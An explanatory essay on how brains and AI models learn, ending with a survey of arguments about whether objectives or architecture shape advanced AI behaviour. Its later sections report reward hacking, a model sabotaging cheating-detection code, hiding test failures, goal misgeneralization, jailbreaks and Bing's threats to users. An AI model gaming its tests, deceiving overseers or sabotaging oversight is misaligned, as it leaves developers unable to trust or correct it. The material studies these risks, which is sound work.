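Blind children learn to talk fluently, and they learn words for things they can't see. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl and sighted children wearing blindfolds. When they told the girl to "look up", she kept her head still and raised her hands, while the sighted children tilted their heads back. The girl had learned a meaning for "look" that fitted the way she explored, by touch.

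In 1962, Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never had enough control of his speech muscles to talk but understood complex English. So a child can learn to understand a language without using System B to practise speaking it. But the boy could still move, look around and respond to people, and the blind girl could touch and hear. Even someone with severe paralysis feels hunger and pain and can often choose where to look. These cases show that a child can learn language without sight or without speech, but not whether a child could learn it without a body.

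Text-only models come closer to that test, since they use language fluently and solve hard problems without having had a body. They also pick up much visual knowledge from text, which makes it fairly easy to connect them to image-processing networks. However, people with bodies wrote that text, so the models learn indirectly from human sight and touch. They also need far more words than a child does. A body is therefore not necessary for most uses of language, but it could be a large part of why children learn so quickly.

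### Robots that learn from their own attempts

In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot model called π\*0.6 had improved through practice on real tasks, including making espresso and assembling boxes. The robots first learned from human demonstrations, then made their own attempts while people sometimes took over by remote control to correct mistakes. A second network learned to predict how close each attempt was to success, and the developers used its predictions to retrain the robot model. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

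People still supplied corrections, judged success and decided when to retrain, so they did much of what Dupoux, LeCun and Malik assign to System M. In their March 2026 paper, the three researchers list several newer methods that let robots adapt during use, but call such methods "minor variations over an overall rigid system" compared with a child learning a whole language.

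## How much architecture shapes what is learned

One explanation for why children need so little data is that they have innate structure. This would be part of the brain's architecture, meaning its fixed plan of units and connections. An architecture can make something impossible to learn, make it easier or harder to learn, or make no difference. Comparing transformers with recurrent circuits, whose activity feeds back into their own next step, gives examples of all three effects.

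### What an architecture rules out, favours and leaves alone

Password software often scrambles a password thousands of times in a row. Nobody knows a shortcut for the scrambling functions it uses, so each result requires the one before. A recurrent circuit can repeat the step as many times as necessary, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers per token. Even if each layer did one complete scramble, DeepSeek-V4 would have to write down intermediate results and continue from them to compute 10,000 scrambles. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dragon Hatchling* that a transformer that reasons in writing can in principle carry out any computation.

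A transformer and a recurrent circuit of fixed size can both learn to repeat a phone number from 5,000 words earlier, but it is much easier for the transformer because the number is still in its context, where attention can retrieve it. The recurrent circuit has to hold the number in its activity the whole time, even with no sign that it will be needed.

Differences like this produce an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. Suppose every training sequence has ten tokens and the right answer is always the tenth. "Repeat the last token" and "repeat token number ten" fit the data equally well. A recurrent circuit would probably learn to repeat the last token, because that is its most recent input. A transformer that labels each token with its position could just as easily learn to repeat token number ten. The two rules give different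 answers on a sequence of twelve tokens.

Architecture has little effect on the probabilities a well-trained model assigns to common phrases. Models with different architectures all minimise their loss by matching the frequencies in the training text, so after enough training they will give "door" nearly the same probability after "The key opens the".

Among designs that already work well, architecture in practice mostly affects how easily a model learns. When researchers replaced most of Olmo 3's attention with a recurrent mechanism, the model needed about half as much text to reach the same exam score.

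### Loops, sparse wiring and attention

Most connections between areas of the cortex run in both directions, so a later area can change the activity of an earlier one while both are still processing the same input. In a transformer, information about a token moves only upwards through the layers. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 30 computed for them, except through the model's output.

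Loops also let a brain keep track of time, because activity in a recurrent circuit keeps changing after an input has ended. A transformer tracks only the order of its tokens. In an example from The Transmitter, ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program.

The cortex is also very sparsely connected. It has 16 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 inputs, so a neuron receives signals from roughly one in 1.6 million of the others. In a transformer's feed-forward layer, every input connects to every unit. The brain's wiring is also uneven, with dense clusters and a few neurons that have far more connections than most. Some of this structure could come from learning rather than an innate plan. Kosowski and colleagues trained Dragon Hatchling, a language model they designed, and found that clusters and highly connected units emerged during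 training.

Attention is the hardest part of a transformer to relate to neurons. Most steps in a neural network multiply activity by stored weights, as a synapse does when a spike arrives. Attention instead multiplies a query by a key, both of which are activity, so the score quadruples if both double. The Transmitter calls this operation awkward to carry out with neurons.

Dragon Hatchling avoids the problem by using temporary synapses. The earlier example of linear attention had keys of 1 and 2, values of 2 and 4, a query of 3 and a scale of 0.2:

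0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6

Taking the query outside the brackets gives the same result:

0.2 × 3 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6

The sum in brackets can be the strength of a synapse. Each example adds its key times its value to that strength, which is Hebb's rule with the key as the sending neuron's activity and the value as the receiving neuron's. The query then passes through the synapse like any other signal. This rearrangement isn't exact for ordinary attention, because softmax prevents the query from being taken outside the sum. Even so, Dragon Hatchling performed about as well as GPT-2-type transformers with the same number of weights, from 10 million to 1 billion. That makes it plausible that neurons could do something like attention through synaptic changes that last for minutes, but it isn't evidence that they do.

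### Whether the neocortex is one uniform learner

The neocortex, a sheet with six layers, makes up most of the human cortex. In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it runs the same basic process, and that an area becomes visual or auditory because of the inputs it gets. If so, the neocortex would in this respect resemble a transformer, whose layers also share one design and come to do different things through training.

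In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. When signals from a light reached only the rewired cortex, the ferrets responded to it as light rather than sound. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex is active during Braille reading, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

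An artificial network can develop specialised responses through general learning. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* describes a network that learned to tell individual images apart without category labels. It still grouped images by category, in a way that resembled human brain responses. So a brain area that responds to particular categories doesn't have to be innately designed for them.

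On the other hand, cortical areas differ visibly. In primates, the primary visual cortex has about twice as many neurons under each square millimetre as most other areas. Layer 4, which receives much of the sensory input, is thick there and very thin in the motor cortex. In the rewired ferrets, the auditory cortex learned to process vision, but its map of angles was less orderly than that of a normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply through it.

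The evidence fits a cortex built on a common plan with local adjustments better than it fits a perfectly uniform cortex or a set of separately designed organs. Those adjustments could matter a lot, as the number and size of layers do in an artificial network. Even a perfectly uniform cortex would still work alongside the mostly innate steering subsystem.

### How researchers compute a brain score

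A brain score measures how well a model's activations predict brain activity. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, calculate it as follows:

1. People read or listen to text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and the model processes the same text.
2. The researchers select 128 of the model's units that respond more to sentences than to a control such as lists of non-words.
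3. They fit a linear formula that predicts each brain recording from these units, with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small.
4. They test the formula on stories or topics that they didn't use for fitting, and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activity.
5. They divide this by the correlation they get when they predict one person's brain activity from other people's.

If the model's predictions correlate at 0.2 with the recordings, and predictions from other people's brains correlate at 0.4, the score is 0.2 divided by 0.4, or 0.5. The division is necessary because the recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1.

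Other methods compare similarities without fitting. If a model's activations are alike for a cat and a dog but different for a car, researchers check whether the same is true of brain activity.

### Evidence that different designs converge

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 630 models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The 594 vision models processed the photographs, and the 36 language models processed their captions. Models that performed better on standard tests matched the brain recordings more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. In models saved at intervals during training, the match improved before performance did.

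The 0.89 for language models is weaker evidence than it looks. The later ICML conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* makes clear that the figure reflects what the pictures show, since nobody in the scanner was reading or listening. Better language models also tend to be larger, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size doesn't reliably predict how well a model matches the brain when every model contributes the same number of units. They also tested centred kernel alignment, the measure that Shen and colleagues used, on brain recordings of language. It gave similar scores to real text and random tokens, and higher scores to untrained models than to trained ones. The measure may work better for pictures.

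Timing provides a different kind of evidence. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used magnetic recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They tested 22 language models, including transformers and recurrent designs. For each layer, they found the moment after a word began when brain activity matched that layer best. Early layers matched earlier activity and deep layers matched later activity. Averaged over nine of the models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. (Averaging removes noise, so single models can score lower; GPT-2 XL had 0.85.)

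The two recurrent designs among the nine, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, showed the same order, so it doesn't depend on attention. Untrained models didn't show it, so it depends on training. It also depends on model size and context. In one family of models, the correlation rose from 0.44 with 14 million weights to 0.96 with 12 billion. In another model, it rose from 0.19 without preceding text to 0.93 with 1,000 words of it.

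*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. All of a model's layers predicted activity in much the same brain regions, and a fixed vector for each word often did as well as activations that took account of context. These findings count against the popular idea that a transformer's layers correspond one by one to successive areas of the cortex. They don't contradict the timing result, because the scanner took one image every two seconds, too slowly to track a response that peaks within about half a second of a word.

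Vision research allows better-controlled comparisons, because many models differ in only one respect. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Conwell and colleagues (2024) of how architecture, objective and training data affect a model's match to the brain. Very different architectures matched the brain about equally well. The variety of images in the training data had the most consistent effect.

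A possible reason is that all successful vision networks learn some of the same things. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for patterns of activation that recur across networks with different architectures, tasks and data. These shared patterns were also the best match to the human brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain. So the networks do converge, but this may involve only a small part of what each one does.

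### Evidence that architecture matters

An untrained network has random weights, so any match with the brain has to come from its architecture and the input. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained language models scored about half as high as trained ones on this match. Designs that combine information from several words, including recurrent networks and transformers, scored higher than designs that use only the latest word. Even a plain average of the words' vectors helped. Within a transformer, attention combined with information about each word's position scored highest.

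Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, give a less interesting explanation for results like this. Brain activity changes over the course of a sentence or story, and an untrained transformer with position information can track that change without processing any language. In three widely used datasets, a baseline that used only the position of a word or sentence in the text and the word rate accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. The advantage that AlKhamissi and colleagues found for attention with position information may partly have the same cause, since the two studies share at least one dataset.

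The case for architecture is stronger in early vision, where the right structure matters more than training. In the primary visual cortex, training an ordinary network to recognise objects improves its predictions of neural responses only modestly over random weights, according to *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026). Hand-designed filters that respond to lines of a certain angle and width do substantially better than learned models. Training matters more in later visual areas. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, which tested an area that represents objects, trained networks explained 57% more of the explainable variation in responses than untrained ones did.

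Some architectural differences also show up in trained models. Shen and colleagues found that vision transformers matched the brain slightly better than equally accurate convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. In the audiobook study, models that read a whole passage at once followed the brain's order much less closely than models that read from left to right and so, like a listener, have no access to later words. However, the whole-passage models were also trained differently, to fill in missing words, so architecture may not be the only cause.

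The claim that transformers are especially brain-like in how they process language has not held up well. It comes largely from a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which split its recordings so that sentences from the same passage could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Brain activity a few seconds apart is similar for many reasons, so a fitted formula can score well using only information about which sentences were close together. Hadidi and colleagues showed that a model given only this information did as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they held out whole passages, transformers no longer consistently beat recurrent networks. Models that were better at predicting the next word also no longer matched brain activity better, except that all the language models beat fixed word vectors. These conclusions apply to three datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other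 recordings, only one split its data this way.

### Same representation, different mechanism

Suppose two systems keep a running total of the numbers 2, 5 and 1. A recurrent circuit stores the total and adds each new number to it. A transformer adds up all the numbers in its context again at every step. Both produce the totals 2, 7 and 8, so the activity of one perfectly predicts the activity of the other. If someone then deletes the 2 from the context and adds a 4, the transformer gives 10 and the recurrent circuit gives 12. Their similar activity on the first three numbers didn't show that they compute the total differently.

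*System identification of neural systems* (2023) tested whether brain scores can identify a mechanism when the answer is known. It replaced the brain with an artificial network and compared six candidate networks with it, including one with the same architecture but different random starting weights. That candidate should have scored highest for every layer, but for several layers a network with a different architecture did. Real recordings are much noisier, so a small difference in brain scores is very weak evidence about which architecture is closer to the brain.

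A model can also predict brain activity from a feature that merely correlates with the one the brain area responds to. For example, language models that have only processed text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, explains that the auditory cortex follows the sounds in a word while the model represents the number of letters, and longer written words usually have more sounds. When Toneva's group removed the information about word length from the model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. They thought to check this only because researchers already understand that area fairly well.

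Stricter tests compare models with several brain areas at once. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision models with recordings of ten people watching short videos, and many very different models tied for the best score. They then tested whether a model layer that matches one visual area also relates to the other areas as that area does. For example, one person's primary visual cortex might match the same area in another person at 0.6, a neighbouring area at 0.5 and a face area at 0.1. A model layer that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 matches the first area just as well but has the wrong pattern, because it matches the face area too closely. These patterns were very stable from person to person, yet even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

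*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reaches the most negative conclusion. It compared language models with controls such as random numbers that vary as smoothly as the real activations, and the models' own activations shifted in time. None of 146 combined comparisons passed all the tests. But the test may reject real similarities, because when Jia treated one brain recording as the model for another, it passed the test of relationships in one dataset and failed it in a second. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that correlations with the brain survived several changes of method and were specific to models trained on human language. Trained language models very likely share some information with the brain, but brain scores alone give no good reason to think they process it in the same way.

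Similar representations are also a poor guide to behaviour. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested how well language models predicted the time that 180 people took to read each word of a set of stories. Early in training, models that matched the brain better also predicted better which words would slow readers down. After about 2 billion tokens this relationship faded, and in larger models it reversed. By then the models could predict the next word better than people can, so they no longer gave low probabilities to words that make readers pause. In vision, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies in which larger models became more accurate but still agreed poorly with people on individual images. Systems with the same representations may also have different motivations, as when two systems represent food identically but only one wants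 it.

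## Whether objectives or architecture decide long-run behaviour

If two systems represent food the same way but only one wants it, their knowledge of food can't explain the difference. Some researchers look for the explanation in objectives, meaning what training rewarded each system for. Others look at how each system is built and learns. The two groups disagree most about long-run behaviour, what a system tends to do after much further learning or years of working on its own.

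### The argument from imitation and search

Byrnes makes the most detailed case for objectives, in *Foom & Doom 2*, and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The case rests on four premises:

1. A system that reliably achieves difficult things gets its competence either from imitating people or from searching for actions that bring about an outcome.
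2. Imitation brings human motives with it, while search does not.
3. Going far beyond human knowledge takes search.
4. With enough further learning, the signal that selects new behaviour outweighs what the system learned by imitation.

Search, which Byrnes calls consequentialism, includes both reinforcement learning and planning. Someone who avoids a stove after burning a hand on it has learned by reinforcement, while someone who puts on oven gloves before picking up a hot pot is planning.

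If all four premises hold, an AI that goes far beyond human knowledge will pursue its objective by whatever means work, and it will be kind to people only if the objective makes kindness worthwhile in itself. Byrnes thinks the brain's steering subsystem makes kindness worthwhile in itself for people, through innate social drives. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent reward for a machine, and Byrnes puts the chance of disaster at about 90%.

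Byrnes expects language models to remain mainly imitators, and so expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that works more like a brain. But Byrnes argues that superintelligent language models would be ruthless too, because developers would have added so much search to get them that far.

### Where a model's abilities come from

Language models use both imitation and search, and the contribution of each can be estimated. Byrnes guesses that, for a difficult proof, pretraining contributed 156 of the 164 doublings (bits) in the chance of success, and all later training contributed the other 8.

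Experiments give the 8 bits some support. In early 2026 Byrnes told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, about a study of models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers (RLVR). When such a model got a problem right on its first try, the original model could usually get it right within a thousand tries. Going from a thousand tries to one is worth log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2025) also argue that tests often overstate the gains from RLVR. They recommend giving both models the same budget and checking whether the test questions were in the training data.

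RLVR also provides little information per token. A pass-or-fail check on a 10,000-token attempt gives at most one bit, whereas pretraining on 10,000 tokens gives a target for each one.

Byrnes accepts that researchers outside the AI companies may not know the best current methods. A reader of the 2026 essay added that reinforcement learning is a growing share of training, so older studies may understate its effect.

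A more serious problem is that bits measure how unlikely a success was, which is a poor guide to motives. Suppose a pretrained model cheats on 1% of hard programming tasks and attempts the rest honestly. If later training used all eight bits to favour cheating, it would multiply the odds of cheating by 2⁸, or 256, from 1:99 to 256:99, and the model would cheat 72% of the time. Yet 95% of its programming ability could still come from imitation. Byrnes's figures are therefore decent evidence about where today's abilities come from, but they don't show that imitation will keep determining how a model uses them.

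### Whether a model that predicts people resembles them

Byrnes thinks that imitation brings human motives because most kindness in human text is genuine. Kind behaviour in the text is rarely the first step of a betrayal, so a model that continues the text will usually stay kind too. Search doesn't have this advantage, because a planner that watches people learns facts about them without picking up their wishes. For example, seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream tells you how to get ice cream, but you will join the queue only if you want some.

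Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that predicting many different people takes different machinery from being one of them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She doesn't get drunk, and if she did, her predictions would get worse. People often predict someone else's anger by getting a little angry themselves, but this works because both have the same kind of brain. A language model has to learn to predict people from scratch, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find other methods.

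The example of the actress is a good argument that a model's inner workings needn't resemble a person's, but it is less convincing about what the model will do. The actress had her own aims before she walked into the bar and still has them when she goes home. A pretrained model only produces predictions, and pretraining doesn't reward it for pursuing anything else. Some hidden aim could still develop, but the example doesn't explain how it would come to control the output.

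Imitation is also less reliable when a new situation differs from the training text. Byrnes mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users. Much of the training text is fiction, which is a poor guide to how most people behave. So imitation probably produces human-like conduct, but most reliably in situations that people have written about.

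Human ratings can do little to separate lasting kindness from temporary kindness, because the two look the same to a rater. Suppose 60% of a pretrained model's tendencies are kind and stay kind, 3% are kind only until there is an opportunity to betray someone, and 37% are rude or incoherent. Training on ratings removes the last group, so the first two grow to about 95% and 5%, but their ratio stays at 20 to 1. In this account, a chatbot's good character comes mostly from human text, and ratings make it more visible. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could change the ratio, because it rewards success however the model achieves it.

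### What the new mathematics owes to search

Byrnes cites human history as his main evidence that new knowledge requires search. People invented language, science and industry without anyone to imitate, using brains guided by reward and planning. But language models' results in mathematics in 2026 went much further beyond existing human work than expected.

In February, entrants in a challenge called First Proof had a week to solve ten research questions with their AI models. Mathematicians had picked questions unlikely to be in the training data, and the models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Later in the year, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens (*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten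 Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

In September, OpenAI announced that a newer model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. It had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, which had been open for roughly 90 years. On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. Each result took an average of three hours of computing.

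These results show that language models can do more than rearrange answers they have seen, and Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. In the interview, he said that a language model might well come up with a concept as new as schemes (a central idea in modern geometry) once were, but he doubts that it could then build on the concept for months without changes to its weights. He attributes success at olympiad problems to the tens of thousands of such problems in print and the limited number of techniques that solve them, but this explains the Navier–Stokes result much less well.

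It isn't known how much of this success comes from reinforcement learning. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reports that the model began training on 28 August but doesn't say what kind of training it was. It could have been a new pretraining run, reinforcement learning on an existing model, or both. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI didn't publish its prompts or the model's name. Google said more about its 2025 olympiad model. In a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, it credited new reinforcement learning techniques and a selected collection of good solutions that the model could consult. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that the company's training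 methods aren't specific to mathematics.

Search during use is easier to see. More than 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. If 10,000 agents had worked separately and a checker had picked the one that succeeded, that choice would have supplied log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits, of selection, compared with 8 bits in Byrnes's example. The comparison is rough because the real agents exchanged nearly three million messages. Mathematics suits this kind of search because a program such as Lean can check a proof line by line.

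Models also rely heavily on what they learned from people. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős that most specialists had tried to prove. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, credited "superhuman levels of patience" and "familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery". The model very likely gained that familiarity through pretraining, while what Bloom calls patience is search.

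The results therefore support Byrnes's premise that new knowledge requires search, and count against his expectation that language models would remain mostly imitators. They provide little evidence about motives, because looking for a proof is a narrow task, similar to playing chess or designing chips, for which Byrnes has no objection to ruthless AI.

The reader who pointed out the growing share of reinforcement learning also questioned whether search and human motives are alternatives. The reader imagined competent adults who forget everything after an hour but might still invent almost anything by taking notes obsessively. They would be searching for what works, but with ordinary social instincts. A language model that imitated such people well enough could perhaps do the same. Byrnes, however, expects that the imitated instincts would not last.

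### When reward outweighs pretraining

Suppose a pretrained model does A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. A earns a reward of 1.0 and B earns 1.1. The earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for change multiplies each old probability by exp(reward/β), and a smaller β means a smaller penalty. The odds of A against B become

(0.9 / 0.1) × exp((1.0 − 1.1) / β) = 9 × exp(−0.1 / β)

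With β at 0.1, the odds of A are 3.3 to 1, so the model still does A 77% of the time. With β at 0.02, the odds are 0.06 to 1, and the model does A only 6% of the time. The rewards for the two options differ by only 10%, and they are the same at both values of β. Pretraining determines what the model usually does until β falls below about 0.046, when reward does.

Repeated training can have the same effect as a small penalty. If developers keep β at 0.1 but measure each round's change from the latest version of the model, A falls from 77% after one round to 55% after two, 31% after three and 6% after five. If they always measure change from the original model, A stays at 77% however many rounds they run.

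Byrnes expects something like the first case in an AI that keeps learning for decades, as in the sealed data centre. No human text would cover the new sciences it invented, so something else would have to determine which new ideas it kept. If it kept ideas because they were useful, its pretrained inclination to be nice would keep weakening. If nothing tested the ideas against results, errors would build up and the system would get worse. Byrnes concludes that "you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both".

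The formula also limits this argument, because reward weakens a pretrained habit only where a different habit earns more. If A and B earn the same reward, A stays at 90% whatever β is and however long training lasts. Suppose A is admitting that a program failed its tests and B is hiding the failure. B takes over if the checker misses the deception, and A becomes even more common if the checker catches it and gives B a lower score. Byrnes replies that no checker catches everything, so a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught. That seems right for a powerful planner, but how quickly it would happen depends on how often dishonesty earns more reward than honesty.

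### Evidence that post-training dilutes human behaviour

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested whether later training makes models behave less like people. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key for real English words such as "bloodshed" and another for invented ones such as "bunkpunk". The researchers gave a model the transcript up to each response and recorded the probability it assigned to what the person did next.

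Pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Their average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models trained to process images. These effects are very small, since researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. But for Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the effect grew from 0.02 in version 2 to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5.

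Post-trained models being more certain of their answers, while people are erratic, can't be the whole explanation. A model's most likely answer matched people's responses less often after post-training, and greater certainty alone would not have changed how often they matched.

The most useful comparison is with Centaur, a model trained further on human responses from some of these experiments. On experiments it hadn't seen, it predicted people's responses better than the model it started from, with an effect of 0.28. So further training can make a model more or less human-like, depending on the objective.

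*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* finds a similar shift in writing.

In a 2026 paper, pretrained and post-trained models continued the same opening passages, and the post-trained models' text shared less wording with a large collection of human writing.

This is evidence of dilution, but not of growing ruthlessness. Some of the largest effects were in reasoning tasks, where a model can look less human by making fewer mistakes. Post-training also includes imitation of chosen examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

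### How one reward can produce different goals

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained on a reward generally won't end up wanting the reward. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the weights change by

Δw = η × R × (gradient of the log-probability of the action taken)

where η is the step size and R is the reward. R only scales the change, and the network may never receive it as an input. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". Nothing in this process has to create a desire for button presses. Turner's phrase is that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

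If the robot later finds out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But Turner expects a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish to avoid this, because pressing the button would make it care about the button and leave the rubbish alone.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the maze example, training selected for heading to the corner as strongly as for touching the coin.

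Experiments published in 2022 support this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a DeepMind study from the same year, a program learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the program kept following and lost points. Its weights were no longer changing, so losing points couldn't correct the habit.

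Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 programs on a simplified maze. Given a choice between an object with the right colour and one with the right shape, programs with the same architecture and reward could develop different preferences even if they differed only in the random numbers used in training, so neither architecture nor reward could explain the difference.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, argues that evolution shaped people's innate rewards and way of learning, but not their adult values directly. He is responding to pessimists, who often argue that evolution selected people for having descendants and got people who want ice cream instead, so training can't reliably produce the goals that developers intend. Pope replies that people come to like ice cream because eating it triggers innate rewards for sugar and fat. He concludes that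 developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions, though he grants that this isn't easy. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at around 5%.

Turner's argument has weakened for language models. He limited it to methods that don't plan with a model of the future, and it partly relied on the assumption that a new learner has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In a note added in 2025, Turner concedes that pretraining can supply such thoughts from the start. He also accepts that training on many different tasks may favour an interest in reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. The coin experiment supports this second point, because varied levels separate the coin from the end of the level.

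Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts these possibilities into one framework, the behavioural selection model. Under this model, training favours any motive that produces behaviour which gets the motive selected. A desire for reward, a set of useful habits and an unrelated long-term goal can all do this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers a desire for reward plausible because it is simple and leads directly to rewarded behaviour. But *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that systems that behave almost identically in training can act very differently once deployed. The framework doesn't cover what happens when a system reflects on its own motives.

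### Cheating in Anthropic's training tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, tested how a narrow reward affects wider behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks chosen from Anthropic's own training because they allowed cheating. One trick was to make a program exit with a signal that the tests had passed.

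After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in situations unrelated to the tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on human ratings made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still behaved badly in many longer tasks where it acted on its own.

The researchers then repeated the training, this time telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%.

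The experiment partly supports Byrnes, because rewarding cheating on a narrow set of tasks made the model behave worse in general. It also supports Turner, because the models generalised very differently with and without the instruction, even though the architecture, the reward and the amount of cheating were nearly the same. This is probably because human text associates cheating with bad character when it is forbidden, but not when the rules allow it. If so, pretraining still shaped what the model learned from the reward.

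### Planning as part of the design

Some researchers think the most important question is whether a system plans. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* distinguishes direct optimisation, which works out the best action at the time, from amortised optimisation, which applies habits learned earlier. A chess program that searches through future moves uses direct optimisation, while a network that picks a move without searching uses amortised optimisation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined them. Turner likewise suspects the key factor is how much of a system's computation goes into search while it is running.

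DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero provides an unusually clean comparison. With search, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network without search had 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. Both versions had learned to win at Go, so adding search made the program better at pursuing the same objective.

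The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the network trained by self-play, but the self-taught program beat the imitation-trained one within a day of training. The two networks had the same design but different objectives, although their training games also differed. Imitation produced human-like play and search went beyond it, which closely fits Byrnes's account. However, Go has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, and few goals outside games are so easy to specify.

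### Two meanings of "architecture"

Part of the disagreement is about what "architecture" means. In studies that compare transformers with recurrent networks, it means the fixed plan of units and connections. Byrnes uses it more broadly. He told Liron that people's open-ended learning comes from a "brain architecture" based on planning and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the architecture of language models is very different from that of humans, without separating the network from the way it learns.

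| Feature | Part of the architecture in the narrow sense? | In Byrnes's broader sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention or recurrent connections | Yes | Yes |
| A built-in planning procedure | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from reward | No, this is the objective and the learning rule | Yes |
| Weights that keep changing during use | No, this concerns deployment | Probably |

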